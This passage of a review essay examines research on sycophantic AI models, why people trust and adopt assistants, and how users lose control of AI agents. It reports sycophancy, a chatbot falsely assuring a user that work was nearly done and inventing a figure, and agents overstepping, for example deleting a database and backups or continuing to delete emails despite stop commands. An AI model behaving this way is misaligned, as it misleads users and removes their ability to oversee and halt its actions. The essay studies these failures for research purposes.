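Their headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which means 49 percentage points. The preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under almost the same title, lists the figures for the requests for advice. Among replies that took a clear position, people affirmed the user's action 39.1 per cent of the time, while the models averaged 87.4 per cent and ranged from 77 to 94. The gap is 48 percentage points, so the models affirmed users 2.2 times as often as people did.

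On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the user in 51 per cent of cases. People did so in none because of how the researchers chose the posts, so a relative increase can't be calculated. According to Stanford (2026), where most of the researchers work, the 49 per cent figure covers both the advice requests and the Reddit posts. The gaps between the models and people on these were 48 and 51 percentage points, which average about 49. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful actions, but that test had no human comparison.

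The percentages for advice and harmful actions all exclude replies that took no clear position, which were the majority. Across all replies to the requests for advice, the preprint's figures imply that the models explicitly affirmed the user in about 25 per cent of cases and people did in about 12 per cent. The gap in explicit disapproval was larger, at about 3 per cent for the models and 19 per cent for people, so these models perhaps differ from people more in rarely telling users they are wrong than in often affirming them.

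The human responses in the comparison came from advice columnists and highly rated Reddit comments, which may be blunter than a friend would be. Cheng and colleagues tested the models between March and August 2025, and the newest of them, GPT-5, is no longer the latest. Rates for harmful actions varied widely between the models, from 22 per cent for one of the Qwen models to 71 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

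### Agreement about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a conflict taken from the Reddit forum, such as one in which a man told relatives about his wife's pregnancy shortly after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. They then read a reply that said they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to regard the person's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable, and to be polite and empathetic in both cases.

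The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were when the AI agreed with them, in points on scales of about seven:

| Rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
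| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Agreement raised trust in both senses, by 8 or 9 per cent in the live chat. It also made people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those the AI had contradicted apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those it had agreed with. These messages are stronger evidence than ratings of intentions, though nobody sent them.

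The increase in moral trust matters for the hypothesis that people trust assistants because the assistants go along with them. Agreement seems to raise trust in an assistant's alignment about as much as trust in its competence, so people apparently take it as a sign of good character. If the Reddit community's verdict is right, this trust was misplaced in the imagined conflicts, because the assistant that received more of it gave the worse advice.

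In the live chat, neither version of the assistant deserved much trust. Each version's verdict was set before participants told their story, and the researchers deliberately asked about conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side. Someone who had done little wrong and was told eight times that their actions were unacceptable would have good reason to trust the assistant less. Some of the gap in trust may therefore be a fair reaction to an assistant that judged people too harshly.

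The experiments also can't show whether agreement raises trust or disapproval lowers it, because no group received a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues considered including a neutral condition but found that people often read neutral replies as agreement. Users may therefore take agreement for granted and change their opinion of the assistant mainly when it objects.

In the second experiment, half of the participants believed that another person had written the reply. They trusted it considerably more than those who believed an AI had written it, by 0.56 points for ability and 1.09 for morals. Yet the reply changed both groups' views of the conflict by about the same amount. Under the hypothesis, trust leads to reliance, but here agreement swayed people about as much when they trusted its source less. Labeling advice as AI-written would therefore probably do little to protect people from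 being swayed by it.

### Liking, learning and perceived bias

People may like an agreeable chatbot more but learn less from it. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that chimes in"), describes an experiment on this by Hall and Hart in *Computers in Human Behavior*. In the experiment, 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model without special instructions.

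People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed answers. Lee gives no effect sizes and mentions no measure of trust, so the experiment is better evidence about liking and use than about trust. It also didn't test whether anyone made a better decision, and participants' feeling that they had learned more is weak evidence that they did.

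The unmodified chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and how much thought people put into their answers. This partly fills the gap left by Cheng and colleagues. If adding validation to an ordinary chatbot changes little and adding challenge changes a lot, people may penalize disagreement more than they reward agreement. The ordinary chatbot could also have been validating people already. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users at rates close to those of the sycophantic version when they continued the same live conversations.

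Lee blames training models on the answers people prefer, and notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after the model became noticeably flattering.

People can also mistake agreement for objectivity. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) summarises three experiments by Rathje and colleagues. Participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, and the sycophantic chatbots led them to rate themselves further above average on desirable traits. In the live-chat study by Cheng and colleagues, people described the AI as fair or objective about equally often whether it agreed with everything they had done or with none of it (7 and 8 per cent of written comments). Those who saw the AI as more objective were also more affected by its agreement.

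Part of this is reasonable. People who have good grounds for an opinion should expect a competent adviser to share it. Suppose the tenant is 80 per cent sure that the law allows withholding rent. A good assistant answers such yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a poor one guesses. From the tenant's point of view, the chance that each will agree is

good assistant: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

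poor assistant: 0.5

Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the assistant is good by 0.74 / 0.5, or about 1.5, while disagreement multiplies them by 0.26 / 0.5, or about 0.5. Even a calm tenant who feels no threat to their freedom should trust the assistant less after it disagrees. A tenant who is 95 per cent sure should lower the odds to less than a third of their previous value. This reasoning could explain the results without reactance, and none of these experiments separates the two explanations.

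The calculation changes if the tenant suspects that the assistant is either good or a flatterer that always agrees. Agreement then lowers the odds that the assistant is good, multiplying them by 0.74 / 1, and a single disagreement shows that it is not a flatterer. The figures are invented, but the same reasoning could explain why praise matters so much in Sun and Wang's experiment. Praise may alert people to the possibility of flattery, so that they then treat the agent's agreement as evidence against it. The same agreement in a neutral tone looks like independent judgement.

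### When people see through agreement

Carro found that people trusted a sycophantic chatbot less, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues found. The experiment compared standard ChatGPT with a version that endorsed people's guesses, and people could choose whether to use their chatbot after the first question. Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 (94 per cent) used and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 (58 per cent) with the sycophantic version. On a trust questionnaire given before and after the task, average trust rose with standard ChatGPT and fell with the sycophantic version, though the average change on each item was less than one point on a five-point scale.

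Half of the participants in each group saw the correct answer after each question. Carro included this to find out whether people distrust flattery itself or only the mistakes it leads to, and concludes that trust fell whether or not they saw the answers. The questionnaire doesn't clearly support that, because the drop was significant among people who saw the answers (p = 0.0016) but not among those who didn't (p = 0.26). With only about 25 people in each of these groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop among those who didn't see the answers, so it doesn't establish that trust fell only among those who did.

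Participants' behaviour fits Carro's conclusion better. Of the 29 people who stayed with the sycophantic chatbot throughout, 16 never saw the correct answers and 13 did, so seeing them made little difference. Twelve of those 16 also said the chatbot was unreliable because it tended to agree with them. They could work out that a chatbot endorsing every guess is useless for checking guesses, even without knowing whether any particular guess was wrong.

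The flattery was unusually easy to spot. Carro describes it as highly exaggerated, and many participants recognised it as abnormal and blamed the customised version or the prompt they had to enter. When Carro asked whether they would keep using language models, 38 per cent said they would under different conditions, such as with the standard version. Carro also rejected 70 of 170 participants, some because the chatbot gave them accurate answers instead of flattery. That makes sense for testing flattery, but it removed the inconsistency that people would find in an ordinary assistant. Because the comparison was with a chatbot meant to answer correctly, the lower trust may partly be a reaction to getting no real help.

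The conflicting results fit together if they depend on whether people can check an answer and whether they notice the flattery. Nobody has varied both in one experiment, so the table is a prediction:

| | Flattery goes unnoticed | User notices the flattery |
|---|---|---|
| User can check the answer | Trust rises until a mistake comes to light | Trust falls quickly |
| User can't check the answer | Trust rises and stays high | Trust probably falls, but use may continue |

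Carro's participants noticed the flattery, so they belong in the right-hand column, and those who saw the correct answers belong in its top row. Most of Cheng and colleagues' participants seem to belong at the bottom left, because there is no answer key for who was at fault in a quarrel, and few people have reason to suspect an assistant that politely takes their side. The people whom Sun and Wang's agent both agreed with and praised are probably at the bottom right, since they had no simple way to check an opinion about self-driving cars but could tell that the agent was trying to please them.

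None of the experiments covers the top left, which may be the most common case in practical work. An assistant could wrongly tell the tenant, in a sober tone, that withholding rent is legal. The tenant could check this with a housing charity in ten minutes but has no particular reason to, and might discover the mistake only when the landlord starts eviction proceedings. People who hear what they expected probably check less. Sun and Wang's result is consistent with this, because their reactance score includes looking for flaws and was lower when the agent agreed.

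The stakes could also matter. Carro's participants lost nothing by giving up a belief about when Napoleon died, but someone who accepts that they hurt a friend has to change how they see themselves. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people value thinking of themselves as good, which draws them to sources of validation. If so, the same person might want the truth about a date but support in a quarrel, and might trust different assistants for each.

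### Disagreeing at a lower cost

An assistant may lose less trust by disagreeing if it also acknowledges the user's opinion, which would ease the choice between honesty and trust that developers seem to face on the evidence so far. In Sun and Wang's experiment, the agent that praised participants while giving both sides scored 4.03 for authenticity, almost as high as the one that agreed in a neutral tone. Thirteen participants said they appreciated hearing other views from an agent that also acknowledged their own. One liked that it "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints". Acknowledging someone's opinion before questioning it shows that the assistant has understood it, so the user can't dismiss the disagreement as a misunderstanding.

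However, praise did not significantly reduce reactance (p = 0.115). If acknowledgement helps, it may do so by making the agent seem sincere or attentive rather than by making people feel less pushed.

The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives further evidence that manner matters. They varied the style of the replies as well as the verdict. Some had a neutral, machine-like tone, and others sounded like a close friend. The preprint's figures allow a comparison of moral trust in all four kinds of reply, counting neutral disapproval as zero:

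neutral agreement: +0.61

warm disapproval: +0.41

warm agreement: 0.61 + 0.41 − 0.63 = +0.39

Agreeing with people raised their moral trust in the assistant by 0.61 points when its tone was neutral, but when its tone was warm, they trusted its morals about as much whether it told them they were in the right or in the wrong. The published version gives the interaction as −0.57 instead of −0.63, which leads to the same conclusion. However, the confidence interval reaches zero, and the general effect of warmth was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The finding would need to be replicated before anyone designed an assistant around it.

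A warm manner did not change what people concluded about the conflict. They were about equally willing to apologise whether the disapproval was warm or neutral. This suggests that an assistant can soften its tone without losing the message, but an assistant that wrongly blames its user could do the same. In the live chat, where both versions had instructions to be polite and empathetic, disapproval still lowered trust by about 0.45 points.

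An assistant can also do more than agree or disagree. In the live chat, the disapproving version mentioned the other person's point of view far more often than the agreeing one, which did so in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies. The tenant's assistant could point out how a landlord would probably read the letter and let the tenant decide whether to soften it. Sun and Wang suggest that agents ask users questions such as "Can you identify any potential counterarguments?" This approach is consistent with reactance theory, since a question leaves users free to reach their own conclusions. Hall and Hart's participants also felt they learned more from being challenged, so an assistant that makes this benefit obvious might regain some of the goodwill it loses.

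Users could also ask for disagreement. Sun and Wang propose settings for how far an agent adapts to its user's opinions, and Lee recommends asking a chatbot for the strongest objection to one's view before making an important decision. An assistant that objects at its user's request is still complying, so the user gets criticism without giving up control. The objection should then feel less threatening, and the user would have less reason to see it as bias.

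None of these experiments tested such a setting, and people might not turn it on. Hall and Hart's participants were more eager to return to the chatbot that validated them, even though those who were challenged felt they had learned more. Someone who asks for criticism of a business plan may not think to do so during an argument with a partner. A setting that users choose in advance, while calm, might work better than one they have to remember to turn on during a quarrel, provided they don't switch it off the first time the assistant sides with the other person.

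## Whether people adopt assistants because they trust them or because they feel more capable

Most research on adoption assumes that the trust an assistant earns by complying or agreeing leads people to use it more. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, propose instead that people keep using assistants because they feel more capable with them, whether or not they trust them.

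### The technology acceptance model

The standard account builds on the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989. It predicts people's intention to use a technology from two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is the belief that the technology will improve their performance, and perceived ease of use is the belief that it will take little effort. Later researchers added trust. In the version by Choung and colleagues, the main path is

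trust → perceived usefulness → favourable attitude → intention to use

An employee who trusts an assistant's summaries expects to spend less time checking them, so the assistant seems more useful and the employee plans to use it more.

After their student survey, Choung and colleagues questioned 640 American adults about smart technologies in general. People who were one standard deviation higher in functionality trust were 0.42 standard deviations higher in intention to use the technology. The figure for human-like trust was 0.36, and both were lower than those for usefulness (about 0.57) and ease of use (0.71).

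Choung and colleagues conclude from the student survey that trust affects intention only indirectly. Their model includes nine of the ten possible links among its five variables, omitting only a direct link from trust to intention, so testing the model's fit amounts to testing whether that link should be added. The test found no significant misfit for the students (p = 0.58). It did find significant misfit for the larger sample (p = 0.03), which is some sign of a direct link. Choung and colleagues attribute this result to the size of the sample.

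### What newer surveys add

Pitts and Motamedi (2026), in *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?*, surveyed 229 American undergraduates about using chatbots to learn. Trust had no significant direct link to intention (0.08), but it had an indirect one of 0.26, which is the sum of three paths:

through usefulness: 0.428 × 0.385 = 0.165

through ease of use: 0.354 × 0.142 = 0.050

through ease of use, then usefulness: 0.354 × 0.301 × 0.385 = 0.041

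The direct and indirect links add up to 0.33, almost the same as the 0.32 that Choung and colleagues found for students and voice assistants.

However, the students' trust and usefulness scores correlated at 0.83, and at about 0.90 after a correction for measurement error. When two measures overlap this much, a model can't reliably separate their contributions. The finding that trust works through usefulness may partly reflect students answering nearly the same question twice.

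The link between trust and intention to use an assistant is weaker and less consistent in larger collections of studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 65 articles on AI assistants and found an average correlation of 0.41 between the two, so trust accounts for about 17 per cent of the variation in intention. The results varied widely between studies, and the researchers attribute much of this to differences in culture and what people used the assistants for.

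*Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026) pooled recent university surveys. The average association was 0.33 between usefulness and intention to use generative AI, and 0.52 between intention and use. But for four of the six relationships it examined, the range of results expected in a new setting included zero.

The meta-analysis of AI assistants does not include perceived control among its seven influences on trust. In *The Impact of Digital Assistants on Customer Satisfaction*, however, Mohammadabbasi, Değermen and colleagues (2026) asked 453 people in Turkey how much control they had over assistants such as Siri. People who felt more in control thought the assistant performed somewhat better (β = 0.20) and were slightly more satisfied as a result.

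Control also correlated with trust at 0.83, but trust correlated at least as strongly with how promptly the assistant responded (0.83) and how well it communicated in both directions (0.85). People who liked their assistant may have rated everything about it highly, so the correlation with control may not be strong evidence that people trust what they can steer. The researchers collected these answers in August and September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and measured satisfaction rather than intention to use.

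### Why surveys can't settle what causes what

Nearly all of this evidence is cross-sectional, meaning that researchers questioned each person once. In *Faculty Acceptance of Generative AI in Higher Education*, Alotaibi (2026) found ten studies suitable for a meta-analysis, all cross-sectional. Such surveys can't show whether trust came first.

Researchers disagree about whether trust or usefulness comes first, even when they use the same model. Choung and colleagues put trust first but acknowledge that another study found support for the reverse. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, combined 40 studies in a model where usefulness leads to intention to use AI through trust and attitudes.

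The order in which researchers place variables in a model can change which one looks most important, even when the survey answers are the same. Of the five predictors in the survey by Pitts and Motamedi, social norms (whether people who matter to a student approve of using AI) had the weakest correlation with intention, at 0.58. But social norms come first in their model and affect every other variable, so they have the largest total effect, also 0.58. Usefulness had the strongest correlation, at 0.80, but its total effect is only 0.39 because it comes near the end of the model.

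*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) surveyed 934 people and found that those who trusted AI more also used it more often (β = 0.31). Trust was much more strongly linked to how well people thought they understood AI (β = 0.69). Feeling competent with AI might make people both trust and use it, or frequent use might make them feel competent and then trust it.

Use of AI tools can rise while trust in them falls. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, the share of software developers who trust the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025. Over the same year, the share using AI tools rose from 62 to 79 per cent, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Both sets of figures come from Stack Overflow's annual survey. They don't prove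 that trust has no effect on use, since the newest users may have been the most sceptical, or employers may have told them to use the tools.

### Feeling more capable

Beacock and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or the research firm Gemic, studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and June 2025. Participants first recorded short videos about three experiences with AI. They then gave interviews of about two hours in their homes or offices, and 12 gave a second interview online. In each country, four participants also brought a friend or relative to a joint interview so that the researchers could compare accounts. Google, which makes the Gemini assistant, funded the study, though 40 of the 51 participants mainly used ChatGPT.

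The most common experience participants described was a perceived agency gain, the belief that using AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. This is broader than the feeling of causing an action, which researchers try to measure with intentional binding. It also differs from perceived control, because someone can credit a chatbot with improving their life but still be unable to make it follow an instruction. Beacock and colleagues distinguish five kinds of gain:

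| Kind of agency | What people felt more able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Complete particular tasks | Fixing a door after ChatGPT recognised a part in a photo |
| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | Organising ideas through conversations about philosophy |
| Affective | Understand and manage emotions | Calming down enough to judge a situation clearly |
| Relational | Deal with other people | Analysing an interviewer's personality before a job interview |
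| Structural | Deal with institutions and complex systems | Learning enough about autism to question a son's clinicians |

Most people reported more than one kind of gain, and structural gains were less common than the others. A worker in Singapore felt that AI had improved her writing and speaking, and credited it with her higher pay and greater respect from male colleagues.

Some participants attributed these gains to the time AI saved them. One woman could now take two-hour lunches with colleagues. Others said AI gave them confidence. An early-career musician felt that her chatbot was invested in her growth and reminded her of her good qualities. A sycophantic chatbot could raise a musician's confidence in this way without improving her music.

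### When the assistant fails

People who felt more capable kept using AI nearly as much after it made mistakes, even serious ones. Rhonda (a pseudonym), a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It agreed and assured her several times that the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting, it failed to deliver, and she had to make the presentation herself. She was angry, but said "it wasn't like I'm not going to use it anymore".

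Rhonda was weighing the failure, which lost her an evening, against much larger benefits. She said that AI had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and that it had taken her from 60 per cent of her potential to more than 80. Still, a refusal at the start would have served her better than repeated assurances, because she would have had more time to do the work.

Sal, an American medical student, asked a chatbot for investment advice and discovered only after a long conversation that it had made up a key figure. When he demanded to know how it would avoid doing this again, it replied with a fire emoji. He laughed the episode off, saying that "trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

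Beacock and colleagues use such cases to challenge two assumptions in research on trust in machines. The first is that people need a machine to be reliable before they will keep using it. The second is that they gradually come to trust it as it performs well and withdraw that trust when it fails. Beacock and colleagues instead saw sudden surges of enthusiasm, after which users seemed undeterred by errors. They argue that people now decide whether to use the technology mainly by how using it makes them feel about themselves, rather than by judging the machine. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) similarly argues that theories of trust in automation explain only part of how people respond to chatbots, which can adapt to their users.

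However, their participants may have had more trust than they admitted. Teddy, a salesman, said that AI was worth using if errors were unlikely and would have minor consequences. Believing that errors are rare is a form of trust in competence, and weighing that belief against the stakes is close to what Mayer and colleagues described in 1995. Sal's case is also ambiguous, because he said he had no trust but continued for some time without catching the false figure.

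### Unstable lives and uncertain gains

People whose daily lives were unpredictable, because of money, housing or a lack of support, reported the largest gains and used AI for more sensitive matters. Angela worked several jobs, had lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends. She called her chatbot her nutritionist, her advisor and her "big sister", and credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with many friends and interests, used AI mostly for administration and lesson planning. He found it useful but didn't feel it had changed what he could do with his life.

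Angela's gains may be larger because she had more problems for an assistant to help with and fewer people to turn to. But people often start looking for help when things are at their worst, and some would have recovered anyway. If they were using a chatbot at the time, it may get the credit. Interviews can't tell these explanations apart.

Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory. Using AI might improve people's confidence without giving them new skills or changing their circumstances, or it might help them now but weaken their abilities later. Travis, who liked how AI helped him analyse data, had recently caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. Participants also generally felt no more able to influence the labour market, government or AI itself. An actor in Germany described "a feeling of powerlessness" about how AI would change society.

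### Who gets the blame

Mistakes may do little damage to trust if users blame themselves, as people often did when an adjustable social media feed disappointed them. Many of the chatbot users Volpato and colleagues interviewed thought users are mainly responsible when things go badly because they control the conversation. One argued that nobody had forced the user to use the AI or advised them to trust it.

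A mistake should reduce trust only to the extent that it is evidence about the assistant. If a good assistant fails on 5 tasks in 100 and a bad one on 20, a failure multiplies the odds that the assistant is bad by 20/5, or 4. But a user may believe that their own unclear instructions ruin another 15 tasks in 100 with either assistant. This user expects failure rates of 20 and 35 in 100, so a failure multiplies the odds by only 35/20, or 1.75. The user is right to be lenient if the instructions really were unclear, but will trust a bad assistant for too long if they were fine.

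Feeling in control can protect an assistant's reputation even when the control is real. A user who has spent weeks refining a prompt can blame any bad answer on the prompt rather than the assistant.

The effect on trust would be smaller if users also took credit for good answers. Some participants in the study by Beacock and colleagues seem to have done the opposite. The worker in Singapore credited AI with her raise, while Lila, who kept revising the same work emails with ChatGPT, berated herself for wasting time. Lila had doubted herself long before she used AI, and she assumed whatever it wrote would be better than her own writing. More confident users were more willing to blame the tool. When ChatGPT got stuck on a task, Teddy kept using AI but switched to DeepSeek, which solved it at once.

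The evidence that blame protects trust is indirect. Most of the people Volpato and colleagues interviewed took the question to be about users in general, and they might answer differently after receiving harmful advice themselves. People can also hold a user responsible for harm and still think the assistant helped cause it, just as someone can blame a driver for a crash and still refuse to get into the car.

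### Telling the two accounts apart

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict after a serious error:

| | If trust drives use | If feeling capable drives use |
|---|---|---|
| Overall use | Falls along with trust | Holds up even if trust falls |
| Who cuts back most | People whose trust fell furthest | People who now feel less capable |
| What brings them back | A run of reliable results | Help with something that matters to them |

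Rhonda's behaviour fits the right-hand column, but it's weaker evidence against the standard account than it seems. In Pitts and Motamedi's survey, trust had a total effect of 0.33 on intention. If an error lowered someone's trust by half a standard deviation, the model would predict that their intention would fall by only about 0.17 standard deviations, which an interviewer could easily miss. The standard account also gives usefulness a larger role than trust, and instrumental agency is very close to usefulness. What Beacock and colleagues add is mainly the other four kinds of gain and the broader feeling of having more potential, which a question about performance would hardly capture.

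People can also use AI regularly without feeling more capable. Isaac, a young man in the semiconductor industry in Singapore, often used AI to look things up but reported no gain in agency. He had felt in control of his life since childhood. Other people keep using AI because they have no good alternative. In interviews for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), people who used chatbots for emotional support knew about risks such as dependency and sycophancy but continued because stopping would have meant losing immediate, affordable support. Continued use therefore isn't good evidence that people feel more capable or that they trust the assistant.

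The biggest weakness of the rival account is its sample. Beacock and colleagues deliberately recruited committed users, which makes sense for studying the effects of long use but not for finding out whether errors drive people away. Suppose 100 people experience a serious error and 40 of them give up AI. A study that recruits only daily users can reach only the other 60, all of whom will say the error didn't stop them. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) points out a similar problem with surveys, which tend to recruit people who are already interested in AI and miss casual or frustrated users.

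Beacock and colleagues also describe patterns without counting how many of the 51 participants felt more capable or kept using AI after a serious error. In early 2025, the participants mainly used chatbots, whose bad answers they could often discard. They might have been less forgiving of an agent that had sent the wrong presentation to investors.

A better test would recruit people before they become regular users and measure each week how much they trust the assistant and how capable they feel. Partway through, the researchers would have the assistant make a serious but reversible mistake for half of them, chosen at random. They would record how much everyone used the assistant over the following month and keep interviewing the people who quit.

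## Felt control and actual control when assistants act

A chatbot's bad answer has no effect until somebody uses it. An assistant that sends, deletes or buys things lacks this safeguard, because it acts on its own reading of an instruction. Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler tells an agent to "sort out the rent until this is fixed". The agent could draft a letter, email it to the landlord or cancel the tenant's standing order at the bank. All of these are fair readings, but the tenant may have meant to authorise only the draft.

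An agent can therefore comply with a request and still go beyond what its user meant to allow. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents involving AI systems into 12 kinds of failure. The most common, with 261 incidents, was the boundary violation, in which a system does more than the user understood they had delegated. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The incidents come from public databases, which favour severe and newsworthy cases, so the counts don't show how often agents overstep.

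Agents can also leave their users no time to object. In 60 of the incidents, people could see something going wrong but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of these involved systems working largely on their own. One coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds.

Permissions give users only partial control over an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents can respect their permissions and still exceed the task. For example, a tenant who lets an agent send email has technically permitted it to email the landlord, even if the tenant didn't want that email sent. Denying a permission may not stop the agent either, because agents are designed to look for another way to finish. This is helpful if the agent can manage without a private file, but not if the user objected to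 what the agent was trying to do.

### Trust depends on the task

In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. After each task they rated it on scales from 1 to 5, including how far they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
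| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students' trust differed between the five tasks, according to a Friedman test, which compares how each student ranked them (χ²(4) = 16.08, p = .003). Trust was significantly lower for the email than for every other task except the schedule, and the wish for approval was significantly higher for the email than for all four other tasks. A single question about trust in "the agent" would not have shown these differences between tasks.

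The researchers call the students' reaction to the email *delegation regret*. People feel it when they accept that an agent did the work competently but regret that it acted without their explicit approval. When asked what was most confusing or risky about the task, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student called sending the email without asking risky but added that the agent "did a good job with the information provided".

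The students asked the agent to write and send an email, and it did so at once, without objecting. Yet they trusted it least on this task, which fits poorly with the hypothesis that compliance earns trust. One student acknowledged having told the agent to send the email but still expected it to pause first. The students wanted something closer to the tenant's second assistant, which waited for confirmation. However, the study did not include an agent that paused, so it can't show that pausing would have raised trust.

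The students also rated the email as the least successful task, so part of the drop in trust may be disappointment with the result. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the fact that nobody could take the email back and another person would see it. They argue that high stakes alone don't explain it, because students trusted the agent much more with the assignment check, which had the highest stakes. But the email differed from the other tasks in both ways, so we can't tell from the study which one mattered. The researchers did class the assignment check as irreversible too, but the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it.

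Eight of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file to their folder, even though the file was private and easy to delete. This suggests that people may also mind not being told what an agent does.

These results are only a first indication, because the study involved 20 students from one university, used single-question ratings and gave everyone the tasks in the same order. The students also knew that the email would go to a test account, and they might have minded more if a real professor had received it.

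None of them ruled out using the agent, although 18 thought it riskier than an ordinary chatbot. Fifteen asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. But people who already have prompts, rules and stop buttons can still lose control of an agent.

### The perceived control contract

Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, examined how this happens to users of three coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI). When people let an agent continue without asking them again, they rely on a boundary that Yan calls their *perceived control contract*. They piece it together from signals of very different strength. Software enforces some rules, but a model may or may not follow a written instruction, and an agent's past behavior doesn't guarantee what it will do next. Users tend to treat all of these as one boundary.

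Yan used a script to rank 1,161 public problem reports, screened 106 of them and reconstructed 30 episodes in detail:

| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user couldn't see what a control covered or what enforced it | 17 | Safety rules for a folder loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool |
| The user relied on a written instruction as if software enforced it | 5 | A user asked to see old files before deletion, and the agent deleted thousands of current notes |
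| The user didn't know the agent could do something | 5 | The user's sign-in email address ended up in the project's records |
| A control failed | 3 | The agent deleted a branch of a project twice, although the product listed rules against this as active |

More reliable controls would have changed little in the 17 cases, because the existing ones worked as their developers had built them. The users had real control over some of the agent's actions and mistakenly thought it extended to others. Hidden settings also caused the opposite problem in three episodes, where the agent's software blocked actions the user had clearly authorised and offered no way to proceed.

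In none of the reports did the user notice a problem before the action began. Users noticed during the action in nine reports, after it but before further effects in five, and only after damage had occurred in 16. Yan included only episodes with real consequences, and someone who spotted the danger in time would rarely have had one to report. This makes it less surprising that no one noticed earlier.

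The 30 episodes show how people can lose control, but readers can't use them to estimate how often the other problems occur either. Yan chose cases for their detail, coded them alone and was still finding new kinds of technical failure when the search ended.

Users often noticed a problem but could not fully stop it. Their interventions contained the problem fully in six episodes, partly in eight, and not at all in eight. One Gemini user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had asked for. It stopped editing, then reversed its changes without checking whether the user had unsaved work. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case in which a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent delete her emails. It kept going despite her repeated commands to stop, and had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and shut it down.

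From these episodes, Yan derives three design requirements:

- Show where a permission applies. When people hand over a task, they should be able to see which actions a control covers, for how long, what enforces it and what could bypass it.
- Make the result of stopping visible. The agent should confirm that it has stopped and show which actions it completed and which it cancelled. If it blocks something the user authorised, it should explain why and let the user approve exactly that action.
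- State which state a recovery restores. Before offering a "Continue" button, the agent should show what it will repeat. It should also separate restoring the conversation from restoring files or anything outside the product.

The last requirement comes from cases where users couldn't tell which version of their work was current. After two restarts, one Codex user found an old checkpoint with a "Continue" button but didn't press it, because the agent might have repeated steps with real effects. Yan presents the requirements as ideas to test, and nobody has yet shown that they prevent such failures.

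In the reports that described what users did next, the users had mostly stopped trusting the agent to follow rules and turned to safeguards they could inspect. Control seems to have replaced trust for these users, but they were mainly experienced developers with access to logs and sometimes the source code. Someone who uses an agent to manage email or pay bills would probably find it much harder to inspect the safeguards.

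### How approval becomes habit

An approval prompt makes the assistant wait until the user says yes, which seems to avoid most of these problems. But it gives people effective control only if they read it and can judge what it describes.

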